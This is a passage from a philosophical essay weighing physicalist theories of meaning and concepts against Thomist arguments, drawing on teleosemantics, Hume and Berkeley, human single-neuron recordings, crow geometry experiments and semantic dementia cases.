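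Putnam rejects the argument that the state means meat in particular because ancestral dogs never met a synthetic steak. He replies that they never met tinned meat either. They did meet poisoned meat, but eating it never helped a dog leave offspring, so by the same reasoning the state should mean "unpoisoned meat". Millikan's critics raise a similar objection about the frog. A fly is no use to a frog that a crow is about to eat, yet nobody thinks the frog's state means "food, with no crow nearby".

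Paul Pietroski invented a stranger case. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things trigger. These kimu enjoy the state so much that they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise, and so they escape the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorf, these kimu would run towards it. Pietroski says the state means "red". On Millikan's theory it means "fewer snorf this way", even if no living kimu has ever seen a snorf. Millikan accepts this implication and asks how else an animal could represent something as useful and invisible as nourishment.

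Karen Neander started from the same biology and reached a different answer. A dog's nose can respond to smells but not to nourishment as such, so natural selection cannot have favoured it for detecting nourishment. In her view, a sensory state means whatever the sense organ evolved to respond to. The frog's state then means "something small, dark and moving", and the dog's means a certain look and smell. The dog is right about the vegetable steak because the steak has that look and smell, even if the dog could not survive on such steaks.

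Putnam thinks that we can describe the dog's evolution in any of these ways, and that "evolution won't give you more intentionality than you pack into it", where "intentionality" means aboutness. This goes too far, because natural selection does rule out some candidates. Hearts make a thumping noise as well as pumping blood, but only the pumping kept animals alive, however anyone describes it. Natural selection does not settle whether Millikan or Neander is right, though, since the dog's ancestors survived both by detecting certain smells and by eating nourishing food. Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, argues that no earlier theory has solved this problem, and proposes a new one.

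Papineau and Daniel Dennett think that some indeterminacy in simple animals' thoughts is harmless. This seems right about dogs, but people can tell beef from a perfect soya imitation, at least once they know where each came from. Putnam's explanation is that people use their concept in sentences such as "this came from an animal", which they can accept or reject. A physicalist can adopt this explanation by saying that the human brain state is connected to many others, and that these connections exclude the imitation. Ross would object that the other states need definite meanings too, but their meanings can be definite enough to exclude soya without being definite in every respect.

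### How one state can stand for many things

All these theories concern which things a brain state applies to. They assume that a single state can apply to many things, which Aquinas thought impossible for anything in a bodily organ. The nominalists had an explanation for how one thing can apply to many. Ockham held that only signs are general. A concept, in his view, is a single quality of one mind, as particular as a patch of white on a wall, but it stands for many things by nature, as words do by convention.

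George Berkeley applied this to geometry in *A Treatise Concerning the Principles of Human Knowledge* (1710). John Locke had written of a general idea of a triangle that was neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once". Berkeley could find no such idea in his mind. He said that a geometer uses a particular triangle to stand for the rest. If that triangle has a right angle and two equal sides but the proof never mentions them, the proof also holds for triangles without them. The proof about a triangle in a semicircle works the same way, since it never uses the size of the drawing.

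David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that habit makes the drawing stand for all triangles and not, say, for all figures. The image of an equilateral triangle an inch high can serve for thinking about figures, triangles or equilateral triangles, depending on which other images the thinker is ready to call up. Someone who pictures this triangle may say that the three angles of a triangle are always equal, but then a scalene triangle comes to mind and they see that they were wrong.

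Hume still thought of concepts as images with habits attached, so the thousand-sided figure is a problem for him. Physicalists today usually keep only the habit. They say that to have a concept is to be disposed to apply it to some things, withhold it from others and draw certain conclusions. A disposition can belong to one object and still concern any number of cases. A wine glass's fragility, for example, is a feature of that one glass, but it concerns how the glass would respond to countless knocks it will never receive.

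Physicalists also distinguish types from tokens. If the word "stone" occurs twice on a page, the two occurrences are tokens of one type. Similarly, a thought about stones today and another tomorrow are two events in the brain, but they can be of the same type because the brain uses them in the same way. This is how two people can share a concept although no single brain state is in both their heads.

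A Thomist may object that a type is itself universal, so this account explains one universal by another. But the dispute was about whether a thinker needs an immaterial part, and two brain states can be alike without one, just as two pebbles can. On Aquinas's own view, the pebbles can be alike without anything universal existing outside the mind.

A more serious difficulty is that people can be disposed to make mistakes. Someone who tends to call foxes dogs at dusk is still wrong to do so. Kripke raised the same problem for attempts to explain what someone means by "plus" by their tendency to give certain answers. Dispositions explain how a state can be general, but a physicalist also needs something like Millikan's functions or Fodor's asymmetric dependence to explain which uses are correct.

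The dog's state is already general in one way, because the dog would respond to any piece of meat, including pieces it has never encountered. Hume's thinker does more, giving up a claim about all triangles when a scalene triangle contradicts it. Looking for exceptions to a claim is a better sign of a universal concept than responding the same way to many things. A physicalist has to explain how a brain looks for exceptions, but Hume's description doesn't require an organ to contain a triangle that is no particular triangle.

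### Triangle and trilateral

Haldane argued that causal accounts can't distinguish the concept of being a triangle (having three angles) from that of being trilateral (having three sides), because the two features always occur together in closed figures with straight sides. Dretske's and Millikan's theories face the same problem. No brain state could indicate one feature without indicating the other, and no animal could live longer by responding to one and ignoring the other. All three theories therefore seem to give the two concepts the same meaning, although a person can think of a figure's angles without thinking of its sides.

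Fodor used the same example against biological theories in 1996, along with a second about animals with hearts and animals with kidneys. Philosophers like to assume that these are the same animals. The second example is easier to answer because hearts and kidneys have different effects. A stethoscope detects hearts but not kidneys, and a brain might also respond to one but not the other.

One reply about triangles is that the two concepts refer to the same property, just as two words can, and differ only as brain states. This may be right about what they refer to, but it doesn't explain why the difference matters to the person thinking, who may have counted a figure's corners without yet thinking about its sides.

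A better reply is that the concepts have different parts. The letter Z has three straight lines but only two angles, so the number of sides can differ from the number of angles when a figure isn't closed. A brain could learn the concepts *side* and *angle* from shapes like this, by whichever physical process the right theory describes. It could then combine each with *three* and *closed figure*. The two resulting concepts apply to the same figures, but someone could have one without the other.

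They also play different roles in reasoning. A person who knows that a closed figure has three angles needs a further step to conclude that it has three sides. Every side runs between two corners and every corner joins two sides, so the figure has as many sides as corners. Someone who has not taken this step can believe that a figure is a triangle and wonder whether it is trilateral.

This answers Haldane's example, but Fodor could not accept it. According to Stainton and Viger's (2000) review of his book *Concepts*, he held that having one concept never requires having any other. He and Ernest Lepore argued that if inferences help determine a concept, we must say which ones. If all of them do, two people who disagree about triangles have different concepts and are talking past each other. If only some do, we need a principled way to separate inferences that belong to a word's meaning from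 those that reflect beliefs about the world, and Quine had argued that there isn't one.

Geometers can satisfy this demand in the case of triangles because they have a definition, but it is harder to satisfy in the case of meat. Whether meat must come from a slaughtered animal became a practical question when companies began to grow it from cells in tanks, and people who disagree about it don't seem to be misusing the word. The appeal to parts and inferences is therefore strongest in mathematics, where causal theories help least because something like the addition function isn't physical and can't cause a brain state. The encyclopedia's article on causal theories reports that their defenders usually concede this and suggest that a theory of inferential roles might cover logic and mathematics.

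Thomists need a similar reply. If a concept is a nature as it exists in the intellect, and three-angled and three-sided figures have the same nature, we should have one concept of them, but we have two. A Thomist can say that the intellect considers the same figure sometimes by its angles and sometimes by its sides. That is true, but it also explains the difference by the concepts of side and angle, not by the immateriality of the intellect.

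### The theories in 2025 and 2026

None of these theories has won general agreement. The blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* describes a conversation with three philosophers connected with Rutgers University, where Fodor taught. They told the writer that people there took the whole project's failure for granted. The writer had thought that Dretske, Millikan and Fodor had made important progress, and was surprised to find that this sounded naive.

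David Chalmers takes a middle view in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about how to find out what AI systems believe and want. He reports that few philosophers expect a complete theory of meaning from either the information a state carries or the way a system uses it alone. Theories based on use do better with abstract concepts but often don't settle which of several meanings a concept has. Philosophers therefore increasingly combine the two, as in the reply about triangles, where *side* and *angle* come from experience and the rest comes from reasoning.

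Theories that rely on history also have a problem. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact physical copy of him, known as Swampman. His friends would notice no difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so on Millikan's theory his brain states have no functions and mean nothing. Some defenders accept this, and compare Swampman to a liquid that looks like water but is chemically different.

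Nicholas Shea offered a less drastic answer in 2018, which *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends. He allowed processes other than evolution, such as learning, to give a state its function. Swampman could then have meaningful states once he had learned from his actions. This account also fits the dog, which may have learned about meat as a puppy.

Shea has also questioned how much a theory of meaning has to explain. In *Can a Theory of Content Rely on Selected Effect Functions?*, he discusses a bee whose dance represents nectar 250 metres away in the direction of the sun. The dance is correct if the nectar is there, but Shea denies that anything follows about what anyone ought to do. Correctness matters because it explains why the other bees find the nectar. This makes the physicalist's task easier for bees, and perhaps for dogs. But Shea limits the claim to animal signals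 and to states below the level of the whole person. It is harder to apply to someone who sees that they ought to give up a conclusion because it doesn't follow.

*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) raises a different worry, which is that biological theories explain what a state means only in a system that already produces and uses such states. They can't explain how the first such system arose by citing a mechanism whose states other parts use in the right way, because that use is what needs explaining. The paper does not count this against the theories as accounts of meaning, since they are meant for systems that already exist. But a physicalist who wants to explain how thinkers first arose will need more than these theories.

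The encyclopedia's article on biological theories says the most serious objection to these theories is the difficulty of explaining our most sophisticated concepts. It concedes that no physical theory yet makes clear how people think about democracy, virtue or quarks. Quarks are everywhere, so our ancestors could not have benefited from responding to them in some places and not in others. Even the concept of tomorrow is a problem, because a future day has never caused anyone to think about it.

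Millikan answers that a mechanism can give functions to things that have never existed before. An octopus can match a patch of sea floor that no octopus has ever rested on, and its new pattern has the function of hiding it there because the mechanism in its skin has the function of producing such patterns. Learning might likewise give a new concept a function that no ancestor's concept had. But the octopus's pattern has to match the sea floor, and it is much less clear what a new concept of virtue would have to match.

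## Neurons that respond to a person or a number

Surgeons who treat severe epilepsy sometimes implant electrodes deep in a patient's brain for a week or so to find out where the seizures start. Fine wires at the tips can pick up the firing of single nerve cells, and some patients agree to look at pictures or do sums while they wait. Most of these recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and is important for memory. They help to answer whether a human brain has states that, like the wheel in the coin counter, do not depend on how things are arranged, which the coin counter example left open.

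### A cell for Jennifer Aniston

In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from neurons in eight patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects. If a picture made a cell fire, the researchers later showed three to eight different views of the same person or thing, each six times for one second each time. They recorded 993 signals, about a third of them from single cells and the rest from small clusters of cells that they couldn't separate. Of these signals, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 responded to different pictures of the same person or thing.

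A cell in one patient's hippocampus responded to all seven pictures showing the actress Jennifer Aniston alone, firing about five times in three tenths of a second. It hardly fired at 80 pictures of other things. A cell in another patient responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, including some of her dressed as Catwoman, to a drawing of her and to her written name. It did not respond to other pictures of Catwoman. Since the words "Halle Berry" look nothing like her face, no visual feature can explain all these responses. Eight of the 132 signals responded to both a person or thing and its written name. *An extension of the localist representation theory* cites a later experiment in which a cell responded to pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her name, both written and spoken.

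In one patient, a cluster of cells in the hippocampus responded to pictures of the Sydney Opera House and of a Baha'i temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. The cells also responded to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". The response therefore matched what the patient thought the picture showed, even when that was wrong. A resemblance between the buildings might explain the response to both pictures, but not the response to the words.

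However, the Jennifer Aniston cell is general only in that it responds to her in different clothes and poses, whereas a universal concept such as human being applies to many individuals. Of the 51 signals, 38 were for particular people and six for landmarks. Only the other seven, for animals such as spiders and horses and for items of food, might belong to concepts of kinds. The Aniston cell still counts against Klima's premise that such a material state must carry information about the individuality of its objects, if individuality means their position here and now. The cell itself has a position, but its firing did not indicate where she was standing.

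The cell's nickname also makes its meaning sound more definite than it is. The cell did not respond to Aniston standing next to Brad Pitt, and according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *Encoding of long-term associations through neural unitization* describes cells that respond to several things, mostly things the patient associates with each other. Most of these cells fired in the same way for each.

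Quian Quiroga and colleagues had suspected that these cells respond to more than one thing. A person can recognise thousands of people and things, and the researchers had time to show fewer than a hundred pictures in a session. If each cell responded to only one thing, they would have been very lucky to include it among so few pictures. So one cell's response probably isn't enough to tell whether a patient is thinking of Aniston or Kudrow. The responses of several cells might be enough, if one responds to both women and another to only one of them.

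### Cells for three dots and cells for "3"

*Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers* (Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues, 2018) reports recordings from 585 cells in nine patients as they added and subtracted. The first number in each calculation was between 1 and 5 and appeared as either a numeral or a group of dots. The researchers scattered the dots at random and used control displays to check that the cells were responding to the number of dots rather than another visual feature.

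In 16% of the cells, firing depended on the number of dots, whatever their layout. A cell that fired most at three dots fired less at two or four, and less again at one or five. Like the coin counter, these cells respond to number regardless of how the items are arranged. Nobody built them for a purpose, so a Thomist can't dismiss them as artefacts.

Only 3% of the cells responded selectively to numerals. Six cells responded to both dots and numerals, and only four of these favoured the same number in both forms. The researchers then trained a computer program to predict the number from the cells' firing. It was right 65.6% of the time for dots and 38.8% for numerals, compared with 20% by chance. With dots, it tended to confuse neighbouring numbers, as people do when they glance at a group of things. With numerals, its mistakes hardly depended on how close the numbers were.

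Bittle's example of the 5,000 trees showed that an idea of a number can be exact. The cells that respond to dots are not exact even at four, whereas those that respond to numerals distinguish more sharply between one number and the next. Kutter and colleagues suggest that numerals get their meaning through a link to an older, approximate sense of quantity. That would help a physicalist explain how exact concepts arise from inexact ones, but the recordings give limited support to the suggestion, since the two groups of cells hardly overlapped. The link may lie in other parts of the brain. In *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024) also found cells that respond to zero, both as an empty display and as a numeral.

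About 2% of the cells in the 2018 experiment distinguished addition from subtraction, whether the instruction was a sign or a word. In *Neuronal codes for arithmetic rule processing in the human brain*, Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) studied such cells further and again found abstract codes for the two operations. These findings don't answer Ross, because the patients' sums never had an answer above 9, and plus and quus give the same results for all of those sums. A cell that fires for addition and not for subtraction could therefore equally be a cell for quaddition.

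The 2018 study found no more cells that responded to the answers to the sums than chance would produce, although the patients got over 90% of the sums right. The electrodes were all in the medial temporal lobe, and the researchers think that information about number reaches it from other regions, so the result doesn't show that something other than the brain worked out the answers.

### How a group of cells can carry a variable

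Many cells respond to a mixture of things, but a group of them can still carry a single variable clearly. Suppose that someone sees picture A or picture B and has to respond according to one of two rules. Two of their cells fire at these rates, in spikes per second:

| Picture | Rule | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 1 minus cell 2 | Cell 1 plus cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | first | 4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
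| A | second | 1 | 4 | −3 | 5 |
| B | first | 7 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| B | second | 4 | 7 | −3 | 11 |

Neither cell alone identifies the rule, because each can fire four times a second under either rule. But the difference between their firing rates is 3 under the first rule and −3 under the second, whichever picture the person sees. The sum of the rates is 5 for picture A and 11 for picture B, whichever rule applies. On a graph with one axis for each cell, the four combinations of rule and picture are the corners of a square. Moving along one side changes only the rule, and moving along an adjacent side changes only the picture.

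A researcher who had recorded these cells only with picture A could therefore work out the rule from recordings made with picture B. Suppose the two rows for B were swapped, so that the cells fired at 4 and 7 under the first rule and at 7 and 4 under the second. The cells would still carry information about the rule, but the method that worked for A would always give the wrong answer for B.

Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) looked for the square arrangement in real cells in *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*. Courellis's doctoral thesis, *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations* (2025), presents a version of the same work. It defines a group of cells as representing a variable abstractly if a weighted sum of their firing, fitted under some conditions, also gives the variable's value under new ones.

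In the experiment, 17 patients learned by trial and error whether to press left or right for each of four pictures. Every 15 to 32 trials, the researchers reversed the correct answers for all four pictures without warning. A patient who understood this could change all four answers after one mistake, while a patient who didn't had to relearn the pictures one by one. The researchers recorded 2,694 cells, 494 of them in the hippocampus.

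In sessions where patients changed their answers after one mistake, the hippocampal cells represented the current rule abstractly. In the other sessions, the cells often carried information about the rule for particular pictures, but a way of reading the rule from their activity that worked for some pictures failed for others, as in the swapped version of the table. When patients who usually understood the task gave a wrong answer, the abstract pattern was also missing, even in the second before the picture appeared.

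Five patients did not work out the reversals in their first session but used them in the second, after an experimenter explained them during a short break. The arrangement in the hippocampus was similar whether patients learned from experience or from an explanation. This is closer to what Thomists mean by thinking than recognising an actress is, because the patients understood a general statement and applied it to a new set of pictures.

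The effect was fairly small, and the researchers had to pool cells from different patients to find it, so they did not observe the whole arrangement in any one brain. There are 35 ways to divide the eight combinations of picture and rule into two equal groups. On average across these divisions, the researchers could tell the two groups apart with 57% accuracy in sessions without the quick switch and 62% in sessions with it, compared with 50% by chance.

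Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, found a simpler arrangement, in which mostly different cells responded to the picture and to the question. They asked 16 patients a question such as "Bigger?" or "Older?" and then showed them two pictures to compare. Of 3,109 cells, 597 responded differently to different pictures and 200 responded differently depending on the question. Only 50 responded to particular combinations of picture and question. One cell fired at a picture of a biscuit whatever the question was, and another fired at any of the pictures if the question was "Older?". On the graph, the responses of these two cells form a square with sides parallel to the axes, so each cell carries one variable by itself.

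With either arrangement, a brain can combine any picture with any question without a separate cell for each pair. The "Older?" cell may also be an example of how a brain considers one aspect of a thing and not another, as when someone thinks of a triangle's angles but not its sides. But nobody has shown that the patients needed these cells to make their comparisons. The University of Bonn (2026) calls disrupting the interaction between the two groups of cells an important next step.

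### The examples tested and every possible case

These experiments show that a response stays the same across the examples tested, but not that it applies to every possible case, as the concept of a triangle applies to every triangle. The Aniston cell responded to seven photographs, and the number cells to numbers up to five. Quian Quiroga and colleagues say that they could explore only "a tiny portion of stimulus space". Courellis and colleagues went further by working out the current rule from the cells' firing at pictures they had left out when they set up their test. But each session had only four pictures, and the patients had seen them all.

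Testing more pictures would not solve the problem, since some cases would always remain untested. Evidence from a person's behaviour has the same limit, because behaviour is finite too, as Kripke's sceptic points out. A better sign that someone can think about every triangle is that they give up a general claim when they meet an exception, as Hume's thinker does.

None of the recordings was of a person doing this with triangles or anything like them. A cell that fired at any triangle would help a person recognise triangles, but the thought that every triangle has three sides also needs something that makes it apply to every triangle. Physicalists may be able to explain this by how the brain uses its states, as Hume tried to explain it by habits. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) suggests a way to look for it. It reports that cells that had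 responded to a particular noun fired again when the patient read a pronoun that referred back to it. A similar experiment could compare "every dog" with "this dog".

### Churchland's activation spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that neuroscience can already explain how we grasp universals, a view he sets out in *Plato's Camera* (2012). He extends the two-axis graph to one with an axis for every cell in a large population, perhaps a million of them, and calls this an activation space. Each pattern of firing is one point in the space, and a universal corresponds to a region of it. If dogs produce patterns that lie close together, a dog the person has never met will produce a pattern in the same region. The region can contain patterns for any number of dogs, even though the brain is a particular thing.

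Feser replies that Churchland has changed the subject from concepts to patterns. Churchland says that the basic unit of cognition is a pattern of activity rather than a judgement, and that such patterns are not the kind of thing that can be true. Feser sees no reason to call these patterns cognition, any more than the flexing of a tendon or the secretion of bile.

Feser is right about judgements. The thought that every triangle has three sides is true, and an account that leaves out truth has not explained that thought. But his objection is weaker about concepts. The concept of a triangle isn't true or false either, and Thomists hold that people can be in error only when they combine concepts into judgements. A physicalist can accept Churchland's regions as an account of concepts and explain judgement another way. The patterns in the hippocampus also differed from bile in a relevant way,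 since they varied with whether the patients were applying the correct rule.

Churchland also compares the activation space to a road map. Feser answers that nothing about the lines on a map determines whether an inch stands for one mile or ten, and that a printed scale also needs interpreting. This is true of a map that isn't in use, but if a machine steers a car by the map and drives one mile for each inch, that is a reason to say that an inch stands for a mile. Quus-like rival interpretations are still a problem for maps, as they are for calculators.

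Feser also claims that Churchland's maps are phantasms, which Thomists have always regarded as bodily. The recordings make this hard to accept if a phantasm is an image. Joyce distinguished phantasms from concepts on the grounds that phantasms have a particular appearance, but the Halle Berry cell responded to a photograph, a drawing and a written name, which have no appearance in common. Rey, Gori and colleagues argue in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity* that cells in this part of the brain tend not to represent sensory features. Feser could use "phantasm" for anything in the brain that represents something, but then the contrast between concepts and pictures would no longer show that concepts are not in the brain.

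A Thomist would do better to answer that bodily powers include more than sensation and imagination. Aquinas needed a further bodily power to explain animal behavior.

### Aquinas's sheep and Nieder's crows

Aquinas thought that other animals know only particular things, because all their knowledge comes through bodily organs. Vogler (2019), in *The Intellectual Animal*, quotes his view that animals also have an "estimative power", by which they recognise things that the senses do not receive, such as friendship or hostility. A sheep runs from a wolf because it recognises an enemy, even if it has never met that wolf before. Aquinas says that an animal with this power "shares somewhat in reason", but he still reserved universals for the intellect. On this view, the sheep responds to whichever wolf is in front of it, not to wolves in general.

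A Thomist could attribute the human recordings to a bodily power of this sort, and some evidence from animals supports this. Kutter and colleagues note that researchers have found cells tuned to number in crows, and in monkeys that had no training with numbers. Courellis reports that others have found the abstract arrangement of variables in monkeys, rodents and artificial neural networks. If monkeys have no concepts, as Thomists believe, then such cells are not enough for having a concept. A physicalist may conclude instead that monkeys have simple concepts, and the recordings can't show which of them is right.

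However, if a monkey's brain can respond to the number of dots and leave out their layout, as the Thomist answer allows, then Thomists can no longer argue, as Aquinas did, that the intellect has no organ because it leaves out such conditions. They would have to rely on the intellect's other abilities, such as making universal judgements.

Andreas Nieder, who took part in the recordings of number cells, and two colleagues tested two carrion crows on geometry, which might seem more likely to be an ability unique to humans. In Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder (2025), *Crows recognize geometric regularity*, the birds first learned to pick out the one shape among six that differed from the rest, such as a moon among five stars. The researchers then gave them four-sided figures, for example five squares and one slightly skewed figure. Deccan Herald (2025) reports that one crow chose correctly in 50%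 of its first trials with these figures and the other in 60%, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

The crows did better when the figures had right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. This advantage "did not require learning", according to the paper's abstract, quoted by Mind Matters. People also find regular figures easier, and Nieder told ScienceAlert that crows and people both had most difficulty with the rhombus. NHPR's *A crow's math skills include geometry* (2025) mentions a recent study suggesting that baboons lacked this sensitivity, although they are much more closely related to us than crows are and had much more training.

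Schmidbauer and colleagues conclude that geometric intuitions are "deeply rooted in biological evolution". If the baboon result is right, crows and people are less likely to have inherited these intuitions from their common ancestor, which lived over 300 million years ago, and may have acquired them separately. The result also fits badly with Aquinas's ranking of animals, which Vogler describes as placing a species higher the more it resembles human beings.

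The crows' success with regular figures does not show that they have a concept of a square, since regular shapes may just be easier to compare. Their use of the odd-one-out rule is more interesting, because a shape is the odd one out only in relation to others. A moon is the odd one out among stars but not among other moons, and the crows went on to apply the same relation to skewed squares. The senses do not receive this relation as they receive colour, so Aquinas could say that the crows recognise it by their estimative power, as sheep recognise hostility.

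Vogler argues that Aquinas did not regard a human being as an animal with reason added. On her reading, human perception is itself different because it belongs to a being with an intellect. A crow and a person who pick out the same skewed square would then be doing different things. That may be true, but equal scores on the task are no evidence for it. A Thomist can more usefully point to human abilities that the crows' task did not require, such as proving that the diagonals of every square are equal.

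## Patients who lose concepts through brain damage

Brain damage is better evidence than nerve cell recordings of what people need in order to think. The recordings only show what the brain does while someone thinks. In semantic dementia, a disease that slowly destroys the front of the temporal lobes, people forget what things are but keep many of their other abilities. If the brain only supplies the intellect with images, it isn't obvious why damage to one area should take away concepts.

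### Semantic dementia

People with semantic dementia talk fluently, but their speech has little content. *An update on semantic dementia* describes patients who can repeat the words "violin" and "caterpillar" but have no idea what they mean. Patients lose unfamiliar words first and common ones later. The loss extends beyond words, because patients also do badly at matching pictures by meaning, and at tests of what colour things are, what sounds they make and how to use them. Their memory for events remains fairly good.

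In *The anterior temporal lobes are critically involved in acquiring new conceptual knowledge*, Hoffman, Evans and Lambon Ralph (2014) tested seven patients with damage at the front of the temporal lobes. The most striking case was E.T., an 80-year-old woman who matched only 14 of 64 spoken words to the right picture. Guessing would have given about 6, and healthy people got at least 63. Yet she scored 29 out of 36 on visual puzzles that require spotting how coloured patterns are related, and she could repeat seven digits in order, which is about average for healthy people.

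Neurologists once expected a loss this broad only from damage all over the brain. On a view that goes back to Carl Wernicke, the concept of a banana is the joint activity of the areas that deal with features such as its colour, shape and taste, so no single injury could destroy all of it. Hoffman and colleagues think instead that the front of the temporal lobes is a hub, which combines information from the senses and from language. Apples and bananas differ in colour, shape and feel, but the hub would represent what makes them similar. When the hub fails, people rely on appearances, and some patients deny that an emu is a bird but accept that a butterfly is one.

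To see whether patients could form a new concept, the researchers invented two categories of abstract pattern. Patterns in category A usually had squares, a single shape and a blue background, while those in category B usually had circles, more than one shape and a different background. Each feature indicated the right category only 78% of the time, so the best strategy was to combine all three. Patients and healthy volunteers guessed the category of each pattern, then saw a tick if they were right or a cross if they were wrong.

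Both groups averaged 67%, but the volunteers tended to learn something about all three features (shape, number and background), while four of the patients learned about only one and the other three learned a little about two. One man sorted everything by shape alone. When the feature a patient relied on most pointed to the wrong category, the patients did much worse than the volunteers. They had no trouble seeing the patterns, since they made almost no mistakes when picking the odd one out of seven.

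Hoffman and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which six patients sorted new objects about as well as healthy people when the researchers told them the rule. A stated rule is more like a definition than like a blend of typical features, so Thomists could say that the disease damages the bodily process of combining features and spares the intellect, which still grasps rules. But the patients have also lost the concept of a violin, and Thomists hold that grasping what a thing is comes before reasoning about it. Physicalists can explain why the patients could still use rules by saying that rules depend on other parts of the brain.

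### Loss of calculation

Damage elsewhere in the brain can impair a person's grasp of numbers but spare most other concepts. Loss of the ability to calculate, called acalculia, often follows injury to the left parietal lobe, which is above and behind the area that semantic dementia damages. In 1982 Elizabeth Warrington described a doctor who could no longer do simple sums reliably after a haemorrhage there, though he could still explain what adding and subtracting were and estimate answers. In 1991 Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues reported on a woman who, after a stroke, could not deal with numbers above four but could still speak and reason about other things. In 2001 Marinella Cappelletti and colleagues described the opposite pattern in a man with severe semantic dementia who could still calculate.

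The doctor's case fits the Thomist account quite well. He seems to have kept the concept of addition but lost the table of sums, which Thomists can assign to bodily memory. The woman's case is harder for them to explain. Bittle argued that the idea of 5,000 trees is as clear as the idea of five, however badly we picture the larger number. She could presumably still see five trees in a row, but she could not count them.

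These cases also show that brain damage can impair some concepts and spare others. A single intellect that grasps every nature in the same way wouldn't explain why damage affects concepts of numbers and violins differently, so a Thomist has to attribute the difference to the bodily powers that the intellect relies on.

### Aquinas on frenzy and lethargy

Aquinas knew that injury and illness can stop people thinking. He discusses this in the *Summa Theologiae*, question 84, article 7, where he considers whether the intellect can actually understand through intelligible species without turning to phantasms. An intelligible species is the form by which the intellect has a concept, such as the concept of a stone. He says that people can't understand things they used to know when damage to an organ hinders their imagination, as in frenzy, or when their memory is hindered, as in lethargy.

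Aquinas reasons that if the intellect has no organ, damage to an organ can't affect it directly. Since damage does affect understanding, the intellect must need help from a power that has an organ, and he thinks this power is imagination. People therefore need phantasms, the images formed in imagination, both to learn new things and to use what they have learned. He adds that people can notice themselves imagining examples when they try to understand something, and that teachers give examples to help students form phantasms. He also argues that the nature of a stone exists only in individual stones, so we don't know it fully unless we think of it as existing in one, and only sense and imagination present individuals.

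This explains how an immaterial intellect could depend on the brain, but it isn't evidence that the intellect is immaterial, because Aquinas starts by assuming it is. A physicalist can give a shorter explanation of frenzy by saying that the damaged organ was doing the thinking.

Klima contrasts understanding with sight. Sight is an activity of the eye, the optic nerve and the visual part of the brain, so an injury to any of these would end it at once. But an injury to the temporal lobes also ends a person's understanding of what a violin is. Klima can answer that the injury cuts off the processed information that the brain supplies to the intellect, just as darkness stops us seeing by depriving our eyes of light. This is possible, but it means that no injury could show by itself whether the damaged part was thinking or only supplying information.

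Feser compares brain damage to damage to a written sentence. "Snow is white" expresses the same thought as the German "Schnee ist weiss", so the thought can't be identical with either set of ink marks. Yet if someone smudges the ink, the sentence no longer conveys the thought. Feser is therefore not surprised that brain damage impairs thinking, even though he holds that thinking isn't wholly physical. He suggests that brain activity might be the matter of a thought and the activity of the intellect its form, together making up one event.

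The comparison leaves out part of E.T.'s loss. A writer whose page gets wet still has the thought and can write it down again. E.T. also couldn't point to the right picture, so she had lost more than the ability to express what she knew about the things pictured. Besides, a functionalist can accept everything Feser says about the sentence. The same thought can be written in English or German, but this doesn't show that a thought could exist without any physical state to carry it.

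### Whether the image survives

On a simple version of the Thomist account, the brain supplies images and the intellect supplies concepts, so someone with good images should be able to understand what they are images of. Semantic dementia seems to be a counterexample. A patient can look at a picture of a violin and not know what it is. Five of the seven patients Hoffman and colleagues tested copied a complicated line drawing as well as healthy people do.

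But Aquinas was talking about imagination and memory, not seeing and copying, and the evidence on imagination and memory is mixed. In *The Dynamic Interplay between Loss of Semantic Memory and Semantic Learning Capacity*, patients studied sheets of geometrical figures with made-up names beside them. Later, even those with severe dementia remembered exactly where each figure had been, although they couldn't name it. Asked about the figure called a "neole", a patient replied, "This is the one in third position in the second sheet."

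Their images of familiar things seem to be worse. Patients who copy a picture after a delay tend to replace its unusual features with typical ones, and one famous drawing shows a duck with four legs. The patient had seen a picture of a two-legged duck shortly before, so failing to understand the word "duck" can't be the whole explanation. *Drawing from name in semantic dementia reveals graded object knowledge representations* reports on 19 patients who drew animals and objects from their names, and presents the drawings as evidence that knowledge fades gradually, feature by feature, rather than all at once. But patients may draw badly from a name because they don't understand it, so these drawings are weaker evidence about imagery.

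A Thomist can use the four-legged duck to argue that the phantasm is damaged too, and that the patient can't understand what a duck is because they can no longer imagine one properly. In *Embodied vs. Non-Embodied Modes of Knowing in Aquinas*, Cory describes the phantasm as a form of the brain and a refined likeness that the internal senses produce from what the outer senses receive. She argues that for Aquinas, human understanding is incomplete unless the imagination is active at the same time. One of the internal senses is what Aquinas called the cogitative power, the human counterpart of the sheep's estimative power. Physicians of his time placed the cogitative power in the middle of the head. A Thomist could say that the front of the temporal lobes helps refine the likeness, so patients see the violin but never form the kind of phantasm that the intellect needs.

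This is the best Thomist answer, and it fits the patients' symptoms. But Hoffman and colleagues' hub has to represent what apples and bananas have in common despite looking different. If the phantasm does this, the brain already does much of what Aquinas attributed to the intellect, and it is harder to say what abstraction adds. If the phantasm is only an image of one apple, patients who can see an apple clearly should understand what it is.

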